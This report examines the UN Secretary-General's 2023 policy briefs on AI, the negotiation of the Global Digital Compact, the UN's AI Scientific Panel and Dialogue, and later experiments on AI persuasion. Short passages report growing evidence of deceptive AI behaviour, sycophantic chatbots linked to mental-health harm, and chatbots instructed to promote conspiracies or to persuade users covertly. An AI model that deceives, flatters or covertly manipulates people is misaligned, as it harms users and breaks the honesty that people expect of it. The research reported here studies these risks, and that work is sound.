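# The UN Secretary-General's Our Common Agenda policy briefs of 2023 and what they said about AI

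## What the eleven briefs were and where AI appears in them

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, published eleven *Our Common Agenda* policy briefs between March and September 2023. He addressed them to the governments preparing the Summit of the Future, the UN meeting of September 2024 on reforming international cooperation. Their subjects range from education to space traffic. Guterres discussed artificial intelligence (AI) at some length in three of them: brief 5, on a Global Digital Compact; brief 8, on the reliability of information online; and brief 9, *A New Agenda for Peace*, which covers weapons. The briefs made non-binding proposals that the UN's 193 member states could adopt, change or reject.

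### From an anniversary declaration to the Pact for the Future

The briefs came late in a series of documents that began with the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary. In September 2020, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, the General Assembly adopted resolution 75/1, a declaration in which heads of state and government promised to prepare for crises other than pandemics, strengthen global governance for "present and coming generations" and cooperate more closely on digital technology. They also asked the Secretary-General for recommendations.

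Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* (UN document A/75/982), a report on the future of international cooperation, in September 2021. It contained dozens of proposals, many of them only sketched, and the General Assembly spent much of the following year discussing them. In brief 2, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), he counted 25 Assembly discussions. He recalled that governments had asked what would trigger his proposed "emergency platform", a procedure for bringing leaders together in a global crisis, as well as who would pay for it and who would belong to it. He dropped other ideas after the discussions. The 2021 report had suggested turning the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that has had no territories to supervise since 1994, into a forum for future generations. After several delegations expressed reservations, Guterres left this idea out of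 brief 1, *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), and suggested a new commission under the General Assembly instead.

Under resolution 76/307, from September 2022, governments would negotiate an agreement, the Pact for the Future, before the summit and adopt it there. Guterres cited this resolution at the start of the briefs and added that governments had invited him to contribute "action-oriented recommendations". The UN's *Policy Briefs* web page, which collects the series, describes the papers as more detail on "certain proposals" from the 2021 report, so they cover only part of it.

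The Secretary-General announced the series to the General Assembly on 13 February 2023. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), whose reporters follow UN negotiations, he named *A New Agenda for Peace* as the first brief, but it came out ninth. Aydoğan, Bonaccorsi and Schmidt (2023) wrote that all eleven would appear between March and July, but the last did not come out until September. Governments negotiated the Pact for the Future during 2024 and adopted it in New York on 22 September, with the Global Digital Compact and a declaration on future generations as annexes.

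### What a brief could and could not do

Policy briefs are not binding. UN librarians filed brief 6, *Reforms to the international financial architecture* (2023), as a conference-room paper, a class of informal working document for delegations, and described its content as the Secretary-General's "inputs" to the summit's preparation. In published remarks presenting briefs 4, 5 and 6 to governments, Guterres said that they offered ideas for "deliberations and decisions, which are in the hands of Member States".

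The briefs were proposals, though their wording can hide this. Brief 2 ends with a list of clauses that governments could have copied into the Pact. Several begin with "Decide", including one that would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene an emergency platform. Only the member states could take that decision. Even a clause they adopted would have had limited force, because the Pact is a political agreement and does not create legal duties, as a treaty does for the states that choose to join it.

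A Secretary-General can appoint envoys, convene experts and reorganise his staff on his own authority. The plans in Brief 11, in which the UN (2023) set out how it would modernise its own skills and working culture, were all within these powers. Guterres wrote that the work "falls within my authority" and that he was publishing the brief to keep governments informed. Only some of the AI proposals were his to carry out alone. He could set up an expert group on AI by himself, and did so in October 2023, but a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention, needed governments to negotiate and join it.

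The series also drew on advice from the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, a group of former leaders, officials and scholars whom Guterres appointed in 2022. Its chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, former prime minister of Sweden. In his February speech, IISD reported, Guterres looked forward to the Board's advice on "the most consequential gaps in global governance". The Board published its report in April 2023, after briefs 1 and 2 had come out, and several of the later briefs used it. The Board and Guterres covered some of the same subjects. At an event on brief 3, which IISD's *Experts weigh in on meaningful youth engagement in policymaking* covered, Silke Weinlich of the German Institute of Development and Sustainability recalled that the Board had called for a youth office. The Board had no more power over governments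 than the Secretary-General had. Despite the similar name, it was separate from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group formed in October 2023 with different members and a much narrower task.

### The eleven briefs

The months below are the ones given on the briefs. Brief 7 came out a week before Guterres launched briefs 4, 5 and 6, so the order of release does not quite match the numbering. The proposals are based on the UN's summary of the whole series.

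| No. | Title | Month (2023) | Main proposal | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *To Think and Act for Future Generations* | March | An envoy, a declaration and a General Assembly forum for future generations | Only in an annex, in the title of a UNESCO text |
| 2 | *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* | March | Standing authority to convene an emergency platform | No mention in the text |
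| 3 | *Meaningful Youth Engagement in Policymaking and Decision-making Processes* | April | A global standard for youth participation and a UN Youth Townhall | None in the UN's summary |
| 4 | *Valuing What Counts* | May | An expert group to choose 10 to 20 indicators that complement gross domestic product (GDP) | None in the UN's summary |
| 5 | *A Global Digital Compact* | May | Shared principles and actions for digital technology | A main theme, with a proposal for an advisory body |
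| 6 | *Reforms to the International Financial Architecture* | May | More say for developing countries, debt relief and more development lending | None in the UN's summary |
| 7 | *For All Humanity* | May | Rules on space traffic, debris and resources, and a treaty against an arms race in space | None in the UN's summary |
| 8 | *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* | June | A voluntary code of conduct | Generative AI as a source of false content |
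| 9 | *A New Agenda for Peace* | July | Twelve actions on preventing and managing conflict | Autonomous weapons, military AI and counter-terrorism |
| 10 | *Transforming Education* | July | Lifelong learning as a global public good | Two passages, on jobs and on generative AI |
| 11 | *UN 2.0* | September | New skills and a new working culture inside the UN | A tool for the UN's own work |

The UN's summary mentions AI only under briefs 5 and 9. It is incomplete, because Guterres also discussed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in briefs 8 and 10. Briefs 3, 4, 6 and 7 may therefore also mention AI in passing, but none of their main proposals depends on it. The closest is brief 4's criticism that GDP captures digitalization and data poorly.

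### AI in the briefs on other subjects

AI's most surprising absence is from the list of possible future shocks in brief 2. Guterres defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a large part of the world's population and spreads from one sector to others, and he gave COVID-19 and the 2022 cost-of-living crisis as examples. The future shocks he listed were climatic disasters, pandemics, the accidental or deliberate release of a biological agent, disruptions to the flow of goods, people or money, large-scale cyberattacks, a major event in outer space, and "black swan" events that nobody foresees.

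The proposed emergency platform would probably have covered a disaster caused by AI. Guterres wanted it to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", and a destructive cyberattack by an AI system would also have fallen under his cyberspace heading. The Secretary-General would have decided when to convene the platform, after consulting the president of the General Assembly and the governments and agencies most concerned, and it would have run for a limited period. But the brief contains nothing on what a response to an AI crisis in particular would need, such as access to the companies that run the systems.

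Brief 1 comes closer to the concerns of people who work on AI safety. Among the developments that could harm people not yet born, Guterres listed "inadequate stewardship of emerging technologies" and poor management of "extinction-level threats". He suggested that a declaration on future generations should cover the safe development of technology. The words "artificial intelligence" appear only in an annex of international texts, which includes the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021.

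Outside the three main briefs, the fullest treatment of AI is in brief 10, the UN's *Transforming Education* (2023). In arguing that education no longer fits the world, Guterres wrote that automation and AI could displace many workers and that education systems were "ill-prepared" to teach the new skills people would need. He also called the rise of generative AI an "inflection point" for education and research. Some people expected digital tools to narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils and others expected them to widen it, but he thought neither outcome was inevitable. To show that schools were unready, he cited a UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities, fewer than 10 per cent of which had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. The survey was done within months of the technology's arrival, so it measures how fast institutions reacted more than how well they would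 cope. The brief proposes general remedies, such as training for teachers, affordable access to digital tools, and international standards as "guardrails" for digital technology in education. Its two closing recommendations do not mention AI.

Brief 11 treats AI mostly as a tool. The UN expected it to help forecast energy needs, speed up drug discovery and guide harvest planning. One line concerns the risk of discrimination and bias in AI data models, which UN staff with better data skills could help governments address. The UN also acknowledged that expertise in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, was scarce across its system and that fewer than 5 per cent of staff worked in modern data roles. It would therefore have to rely heavily on outside experts if it wanted to advise governments on AI.

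### What had changed since 2021

Timing accounts for part of this pattern. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the UN's library record for brief 1 is dated 7 February 2023, ten weeks later. IISD's account of the speech in which Guterres announced the series does not mention AI either. By the launch of brief 5, he was devoting a passage of his remarks, which the UN published, to generative AI. He told governments that the world had crossed "a new digital threshold", that nobody could see clearly what the effects would be, and that even people who had developed AI and stood to profit from it were pleading for action on governance. He added that public administrations lacked the technical capacity to keep up with private companies.

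The UN had little in place for responding to AI. UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI was voluntary. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed autonomous weapons for nine years without agreeing on a treaty, and no UN body had AI governance as its main task.

AI was a minor item in the 2021 report. Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact that might cover several subjects, including internet access, the protection of personal data and the regulation of AI in line with shared global values. He also called for internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapons as part of a new agenda for peace. He set no date for either and proposed no institution for AI.

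Two years later both ideas had become specific. In brief 5 he proposed an expert advisory body, and he said at the launch that its options for governments could include an "AI Accord". In brief 9 he asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and for rules on other military uses of AI and on its use in counter-terrorism. The attention to generative AI in briefs 8 and 10 was entirely new. But the ideas of a digital compact and limits on autonomous weapons predate ChatGPT, so its release explains the urgency of the 2023 proposals better than their origin.

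## Brief 5: the Global Digital Compact and the governance of AI

Much of brief 5, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), concerns internet access, personal data and human rights online. The brief discusses AI in one part of its diagnosis and in one of its eight groups of proposals. Those few pages contain most of what Guterres proposed in 2023 on civilian AI, including a request that governments consider funding research on existential risks (risks to humanity's survival).

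### A governance gap

Guterres argued that digital technology had developed faster than the institutions that should control it. He wrote that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. Governments regulate the technology late, he said, because private companies develop it. After decades of underinvestment, few public institutions can compete with those companies for skilled people. He also thought that ordinary law-making was too divided between departments to anticipate the effects of new technology and too slow to respond to them.

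Guterres used AI as his example of how dangerous this gap had become. He wrote that companies were "racing" to sell AI before its outputs were explainable and reliable, and before anyone had comprehensively assessed the consequences. He feared that AI would make convincing false content cheap to produce and change work faster than institutions could adapt, and that governments would use it in courts, surveillance and war without safeguards to keep those uses lawful. He gave no sources for these claims, and in the spring of 2023 several were still predictions. He also listed benefits for efficiency, disaster response and the management of natural resources.

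Guterres counted over 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, many with the same content: AI should be reliable, transparent and accountable, and people should oversee it and be able to shut it down. He thought the world still lacked a way to make such rules consistent and effective across borders, and that self-regulation by industry was "not enough". He wanted governments, companies and experts to examine new technologies before their widespread use in economies, armies and politics, which was already difficult after the release of ChatGPT.

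### The AI proposals in paragraph 53

Guterres put his AI proposals into one paragraph of six points, which contain eight actions. He first proposed that governments work with industry to "urgently launch" a global research and development effort to make AI systems safe, fair, interpretable and "aligned with human values". A system is interpretable if people can understand how it arrives at its output, and aligned if it pursues what people actually want. He named no budget, laboratory or lead organisation for this effort.

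Guterres then proposed that governments consider requiring a minimum percentage of investment in AI to go to governance and alignment. He did not suggest a percentage or say whether the rule would cover private companies, public budgets or both, though its cost and effect would depend almost entirely on these details. He also proposed that governments consider a fund for research and preparedness on "existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution". The idea for the fund came from the Board on Effective Multilateralism, and Guterres did not give an amount or list the risks he had in mind.

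The most concrete proposal was a high-level advisory body on AI. Experts from governments, UN agencies, industry, universities and civil society would meet regularly, compare the rules that countries and companies were adopting, and publish their conclusions. They could also suggest "internationally agreed measures and standards". Guterres placed the body under a "Global Data Compact", which was the Board's name for a separate agreement on data. He apparently meant the Global Digital Compact.

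Three further actions concerned everyday regulation:

- Governments and industry associations would write guidelines for particular sectors, so that a hospital, for instance, would have usable advice on designing, introducing and auditing an AI tool. UNESCO and the World Health Organization could help, as both had already published guidance.
- Governments, developers and platforms would set up human rights and ethics teams and independent oversight boards. They would document and report cases in which AI systems caused harm, share the lessons and develop ways to compensate or otherwise help the people affected.
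- Governments would build up expertise in their own regulators and courts, and would take safety and inclusion into account when they bought AI systems themselves.

The last action was to consider prohibiting uses of technology that have no justification under human rights law. Guterres mentioned tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality but did not name any use that would fail them. To meet the tests of necessity and proportionality, a government must show that it needs a measure for a legitimate purpose and that the harm is not excessive in relation to that purpose. Distinction comes from the law of armed conflict and concerns the difference between civilians and combatants.

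Guterres asked governments to "launch" the research, "establish" the advisory body and "commit" to reporting harms. He asked them only to "consider" the minimum share of investment, the existential-risk fund and the prohibitions. These proposals were also the most likely to cost money or restrict what governments and companies could do.

### The follow-up machinery and its critics

Guterres wanted an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to review progress in carrying out the Compact, point out gaps and possibly encourage a global network of digital regulators. The Forum would not negotiate agreements. Governments, companies and civil society would take part, and a trust fund could pay for civil society groups to attend. A group drawn from states, other participants and the UN, with new members every two years, would help him prepare the agenda. UN staff would write an annual progress report.

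This is a "multi-stakeholder" design, in which companies and private organisations take part alongside governments. An essay on the website Bot Populi objected that such arrangements give companies too much weight. Under the brief's proposals, which partly address this concern, member states would initiate and lead the Compact, and companies could help implement it only after endorsing its principles and aligning their policies with them. Small firms and start-ups would have seats through representative bodies, so that "narrow corporate interests" did not dominate.

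That answer deals better with rivalry between large and small companies than with conflicts between the industry as a whole and the public, since a start-up may dislike a safety rule as much as a large laboratory does. Guterres's own diagnosis provides a stronger argument for including companies. They have the knowledge and staff that most governments lack, so a forum without them would have trouble understanding what it was supposed to govern. But this also makes governments dependent on what companies choose to tell them, and the brief proposes no power to demand information.

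Other critics thought that the Forum would duplicate existing internet governance bodies, and the brief's own annex partly supports them. It lists dozens of UN committees, conferences and forums on digital matters, including the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting since 2005, open to governments, companies and civil society. Guterres replied that the new forum would be the hub of a wheel, with existing bodies as its spokes. The Internet Governance Forum would continue to cover internet governance, and the organisations that manage domain names and technical standards would also keep their roles. In his view, the duplication already existed and would persist without a common framework.

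Governments mostly sided with the critics on this point. The adopted text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* does not create a Digital Cooperation Forum. Governments instead chose to build on the Internet Governance Forum and other processes that came out of the UN's information society summits of 2003 and 2005, and scheduled a high-level review for the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. They were more willing to create something new for AI, where there was little to duplicate.

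### From the proposals to the adopted Compact

Two of the drafts show when the AI proposals changed. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* contains the "zero draft" that governments began with, and its *Global Digital Compact* (2024) contains the May revision. The table compares both drafts with paragraph 53 and the final text.

| Proposal in brief 5 | Zero draft and May revision | Adopted Compact | Result |
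|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research on safe and aligned AI | No research programme; a panel to assess risks and opportunities | No research programme; a panel to assess impacts, risks and opportunities | Dropped |
| Minimum share of AI investment for governance and alignment | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Fund for research on existential risks | Absent; a $100 million fund for AI in development | Absent; a request for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity | Dropped |
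| Advisory body on AI | A scientific panel, with an annual dialogue (zero draft) or a contact group of officials (May) | A scientific panel and a global dialogue | Changed |
| Sector guidelines | A call on standards organisations to harmonise or develop AI standards | A call on standards organisations for compatible AI standards | Changed |
| Oversight boards and reporting of harms | A call on companies to develop accountability frameworks with auditable public reports | The same call | Changed |
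| Regulatory capacity in the public sector | Training, and guidance on AI for public bodies | Help, especially for developing countries, to use and govern AI | Adopted in part |
| Prohibitions on uses that human rights law cannot justify | Human rights safeguards, without AI bans | Human rights safeguards, oversight and remedies, without AI bans | Dropped |

The adopted Compact contains none of the three proposals that Guterres had asked governments only to "consider". It also omits everything the brief said about alignment and existential risk, which was already missing from the zero draft, before governments began negotiating that text. The closest wording in the Compact is an acknowledgement of "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known".

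The drafts do not explain this. One likely reason is that many governments cared more about getting access to AI than about its extreme risks. A consultation that drew over 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting in 2026 provides later evidence for this. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

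The $100 million fund in the drafts had a different purpose from the fund in brief 5. The drafts' fund would have used voluntary contributions to pay for data sets, computing power and training in developing countries from 2025. Governments kept it in the May revision, then removed both the fund and the figure. In the final text, they asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary "financing options" and bring them back to the General Assembly.

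They also weakened the institutions during the negotiations. Under the zero draft, the scientific panel would have reported every six months and given early warning of dangers where necessary. The May revision includes reports but no interval and no early warning. It also replaced the annual dialogue with a contact group of government officials. The dialogue was later restored, open to "all relevant stakeholders" but no longer explicitly annual. The description of the UN's role in AI governance was weakened from "central" to "vital" to "important". The adopted Compact applies only to "the non-military domain", which leaves out the weapons and battlefield systems that Guterres had included in his description of the problem.

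### The Advisory Body on AI

By then Guterres had set up the advisory body he wanted without waiting for member states. It had nearly forty experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, days before governments adopted the Compact.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and other capacity-building, a global fund, a framework for AI training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Governments took up the panel and the dialogue in the Compact but did not set up a standards exchange. Instead of creating the fund, they asked for financing options. They also asked for a proposal for an office to coordinate all the UN's digital work, not only AI, and requested a working group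 on data under an existing UN commission.

The Advisory Body's final report came too late to explain much of this, because the panel and the dialogue were already in the zero draft. If the Advisory Body influenced them, it probably did so through its interim report of December 2023.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Compact, governments promised to create the two institutions but did not set rules for running them. They negotiated the rules over the following year, and the General Assembly set up both institutions in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Guterres welcomed the decision in UN India's *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to respond.

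By February 2026 the General Assembly had confirmed the Panel's 40 members, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). They first met in early March. Global Issues' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026) describes their assessments as independent of every government, company and institution, including the UN. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel.

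The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) followed on 1 July, only four months after that first meeting. It supports much of Guterres's 2023 diagnosis with further evidence. Tanner and colleagues summarised its main findings. The amount of software work AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The Panel also documented links between sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree with their users, and severe harm to mental health.

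Bengio went further than Guterres did in the brief. He told UN News (2026) that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems was growing, and that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in the hands of malicious users. The Panel has therefore returned to the subject of the abandoned existential-risk fund, though it can only assess research and has no money to commission safety work on the scale Guterres suggested.

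It also makes no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought that doing so would politicise the evidence. This protects the Panel's standing with governments that disagree about regulation, but it leaves the harder step to the Dialogue. The Panel itself noted that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

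The meeting's purpose, GDN Online reported, was to discuss how to set rules, and nobody expected it to produce a treaty. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of the discussion. Its recurring themes include gaps in access to AI, human rights, the protection of children, and investment in computing power and skills. Tanner and colleagues recorded the discussion at a later event, where some participants saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance and others found it abstract.

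Both institutions are also temporary for now. The Panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Funding is even less certain. In February, Guterres (2026) again argued for a global fund in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, but it was still a proposal in November.

### The call of November 2026

In the last weeks of his term, Guterres asked for more than assessment and discussion. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, he called on governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the close, he asked governments to "begin discussions" on the framework,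 according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). So it is not quite clear whether he expected a finished agreement by November 2027 or would have settled for serious negotiations.

The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, along with help for countries that could not otherwise implement them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. This resembles the harm reporting he had proposed in brief 5, which governments reduced to a request to companies. Independent evaluation of the models themselves is more demanding than the oversight boards of 2023.

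He told the Security Council the next day that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. By that standard, the UN's work on AI still had far to go. Regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or refuse to license a drug, but neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can require anything of an AI company.

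The report in The Express Tribune described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead, and American regulators as unlikely to intervene. Guterres will not be in office to pursue the matter after his term ends in December 2026. Governments had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke in Bridgetown, but he said he would advise that person that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

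## Brief 8: information integrity and generative AI

Brief 8, *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023), is mostly about social media. Guterres proposed a voluntary code of conduct to limit the spread of false and hateful content while protecting free speech. He discussed the use of AI to rank posts, moderate them, and generate text and images.

### Definitions and the attention economy

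Guterres defined information integrity as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information, and he named disinformation, misinformation and hate speech as threats to it. Disinformation is inaccurate information that people spread to deceive and cause harm, while misinformation is inaccurate information that they share in good faith. Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity or gender.

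He acknowledged that these terms have no universally accepted definitions, and that disinformation and misinformation are hard to tell apart in practice. The difference is intent, which a platform usually cannot determine, and a deliberate lie becomes misinformation once people who believe it repeat it. UNESCO avoids this problem by defining disinformation without reference to motive. Hate speech fits awkwardly with the other two because it need not contain any false statement, and can do great harm without making information less accurate.

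The brief attributes the spread of false and hateful content mainly to how platforms earn money. Most sell advertising, so they profit from holding users' attention, and their algorithms favour posts that people react to. False or hateful posts that provoke strong emotions often get the most reactions, so an algorithm can promote falsehoods even though nobody designed it to.

Guterres took some of his evidence from climate misinformation. Civil society groups tested Facebook's algorithm in 2022 and found that it recommended climate change denial at the expense of climate science. On Twitter, use of the hashtag #climatescam rose from fewer than 2,700 a month in early 2022 to 199,000 in January 2023. The Facebook tests are better evidence for his explanation, because a hashtag can also spread through organised campaigns or a change in public mood.

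### The small part played by generative AI

Guterres considered automated moderation essential but unreliable. The systems can pick up bias from their training data and make many errors in English and even more in other languages. Platforms concentrate their moderation spending in richer countries, so people in conflict zones may get the least protection. Human moderators reported having only seconds to judge a post and being constantly exposed to violent material. Guterres still recommended investing in both human and AI moderation in every language a platform operates in.

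Generative AI takes up two of the brief's 60 numbered paragraphs, one sentence of its summary and the last of its 18 recommendations. Guterres apparently intended this balance. According to the United Nations' *Launch of Policy Brief on Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023), he stressed that alarm about generative AI must not obscure the damage existing technology was already doing.

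Guterres wrote that generative AI had intensified the risks to information integrity. He cited a campaign group's report on Google's Bard chatbot and a newspaper article about researchers' concerns. These were evidence that chatbots could write convincing falsehoods, but not that those falsehoods had reached or persuaded many people. He wanted developers to build in privacy and safety from the start, which social media companies had failed to do. But he defined a digital platform as a service through which two or more users interact, and a chatbot that one person uses alone does not clearly meet that definition.

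The brief's strongest claim, which is about disinformation in general, is that the ability to spread it on a large scale and undermine established science "poses an existential risk to humanity". Guterres's only reference for this was *Our Common Agenda*, his own 2021 report. The examples elsewhere in the brief support a weaker claim, that disinformation can make a disaster worse by weakening the response to it. Many people who died of COVID-19 had refused vaccines or basic precautions after seeing false information, and campaigns against climate science have delayed action on emissions. Guterres did not explain how disinformation could threaten humanity's survival.

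### Experiments on AI persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested how well AI can change people's minds. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject.

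Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

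The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This supports Guterres's concern, since a propagandist could use such a system to spread false claims with little loss of persuasiveness.

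In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they found no lasting effect on a new donation decision.

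In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. It became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to give only accurate information, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Developers' choices may therefore matter more than users' vigilance.

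Participants in these studies had agreed to sit through a conversation, which people outside a study may not do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might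 have had more influence, but it would also have been easier to notice.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubted that AI would have as much influence outside experiments. He argued that it is difficult to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He cited an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found few. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7 per cent of them. He also noted that Republicans bought about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the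 polls had predicted, but this is weak evidence because so many things affect an election.

These results make brief 8's balance look better than it might have in 2023. If persuaders have trouble getting attention, the ranking algorithms that distribute it may matter more than the supply of persuasive text. Experiments on written conversations are less useful for judging concerns about faked images and video, which Guterres also mentioned.

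### The code of conduct

Guterres proposed nine principles for the code:

- a pledge not to use or spread disinformation and hate speech
- compliance with human rights law
- protection for independent journalism
- more openness from platforms and news media
- more control for users over what they see
- more independent research on false and hateful content
- more money and cooperation for fact-checking and training
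- fewer financial rewards for such content
- safer products and better moderation

The recommendations under these headings are for governments, platforms, advertisers and news media. Platforms, for instance, should give researchers access to their data and move away from business models that put engagement above human rights, privacy and safety. That change would threaten most platforms' main source of income, and Guterres did not say what should replace it.

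None of the recommendations names AI developers. The only one about AI in general is for "all stakeholders" to take urgent measures to ensure its safe and ethical use and to address its effects on false and hateful content. It does not specify the measures or who should take them, so it would be hard to show that anyone had breached it.

Governments would be invited to apply the code at national level. The UN would consult widely on the code's content and on ways to follow it up, which might include an independent observatory of experts to assess whether those who had committed to the code were keeping to it. Guterres also promised a dedicated team in the UN Secretariat to respond to disinformation that affected the UN's own work. The closest existing model was the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, whose signatories had published their first reports in February 2023. But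 the EU also had a law that imposed duties on platforms, the Digital Services Act, and the UN has no power to pass such a law.

### The free-expression objection

A code against disinformation could give governments a new excuse for censorship, a danger Guterres himself described. Governments had adopted or considered at least 70 laws on digital platforms in four years, and some had silenced speech that international law protects. He wrote that many states and politicians had used concerns about information integrity as a pretext for targeting journalists and opponents.

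His answer was to rely on existing human rights law. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had 173 parties in February 2023, a restriction on expression must meet several conditions:

- **Legality:** a law must set out the restriction and distinguish lawful from unlawful speech precisely enough.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** these tests, familiar from brief 5, here call for the restriction that burdens free expression least.
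- **Legitimacy:** the restriction must protect an interest that the Covenant lists, such as public health, national security or the rights of others.

Under the proposed code, governments should also not use measures against disinformation to block legitimate opinions, for example by shutting down the internet or banning media outlets.

These conditions would rule out many abusive laws, but they are in tension with the brief's own definitions. Legality requires precision, while Guterres wrote that the lack of agreed definitions "should not result in inertia". Vague terms do limited damage in a voluntary code but are more dangerous in national law, especially where courts are not independent enough to apply the conditions.

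The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on the safety of online platforms, raised a similar concern in the UN's consultation in December 2023. It supported the principles but warned that governments could use them to justify suppressing journalists or increasing surveillance. It suggested that governments disclose the requests they make to platforms, and called for stronger safeguards specific to each principle.

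### From a code to the Global Principles

The UN consulted governments, companies, media, academics and civil society, including through a public online form. The United Nations (2024) published the result on 24 June as the *Global Principles for Information Integrity*, without explaining why it was no longer a code of conduct. The *Global Principles* have five principles instead of nine: societal trust and resilience, healthy incentives, public empowerment, independent media, and transparency and research. They ask companies to publish government requests to remove content and ask governments to be open about the demands they make, much as the Integrity Institute had suggested.

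The Principles are far more specific about AI than brief 8. They include separate recommendations for "AI actors", meaning any public or private body involved in developing or using an AI system. These actors should let independent researchers audit their models, protect those researchers from legal action, and publish the results. They should also train AI on reliable sources, pay fairly for journalism and other protected work used in training, and mark AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin. Users should be able to report misleading labels.

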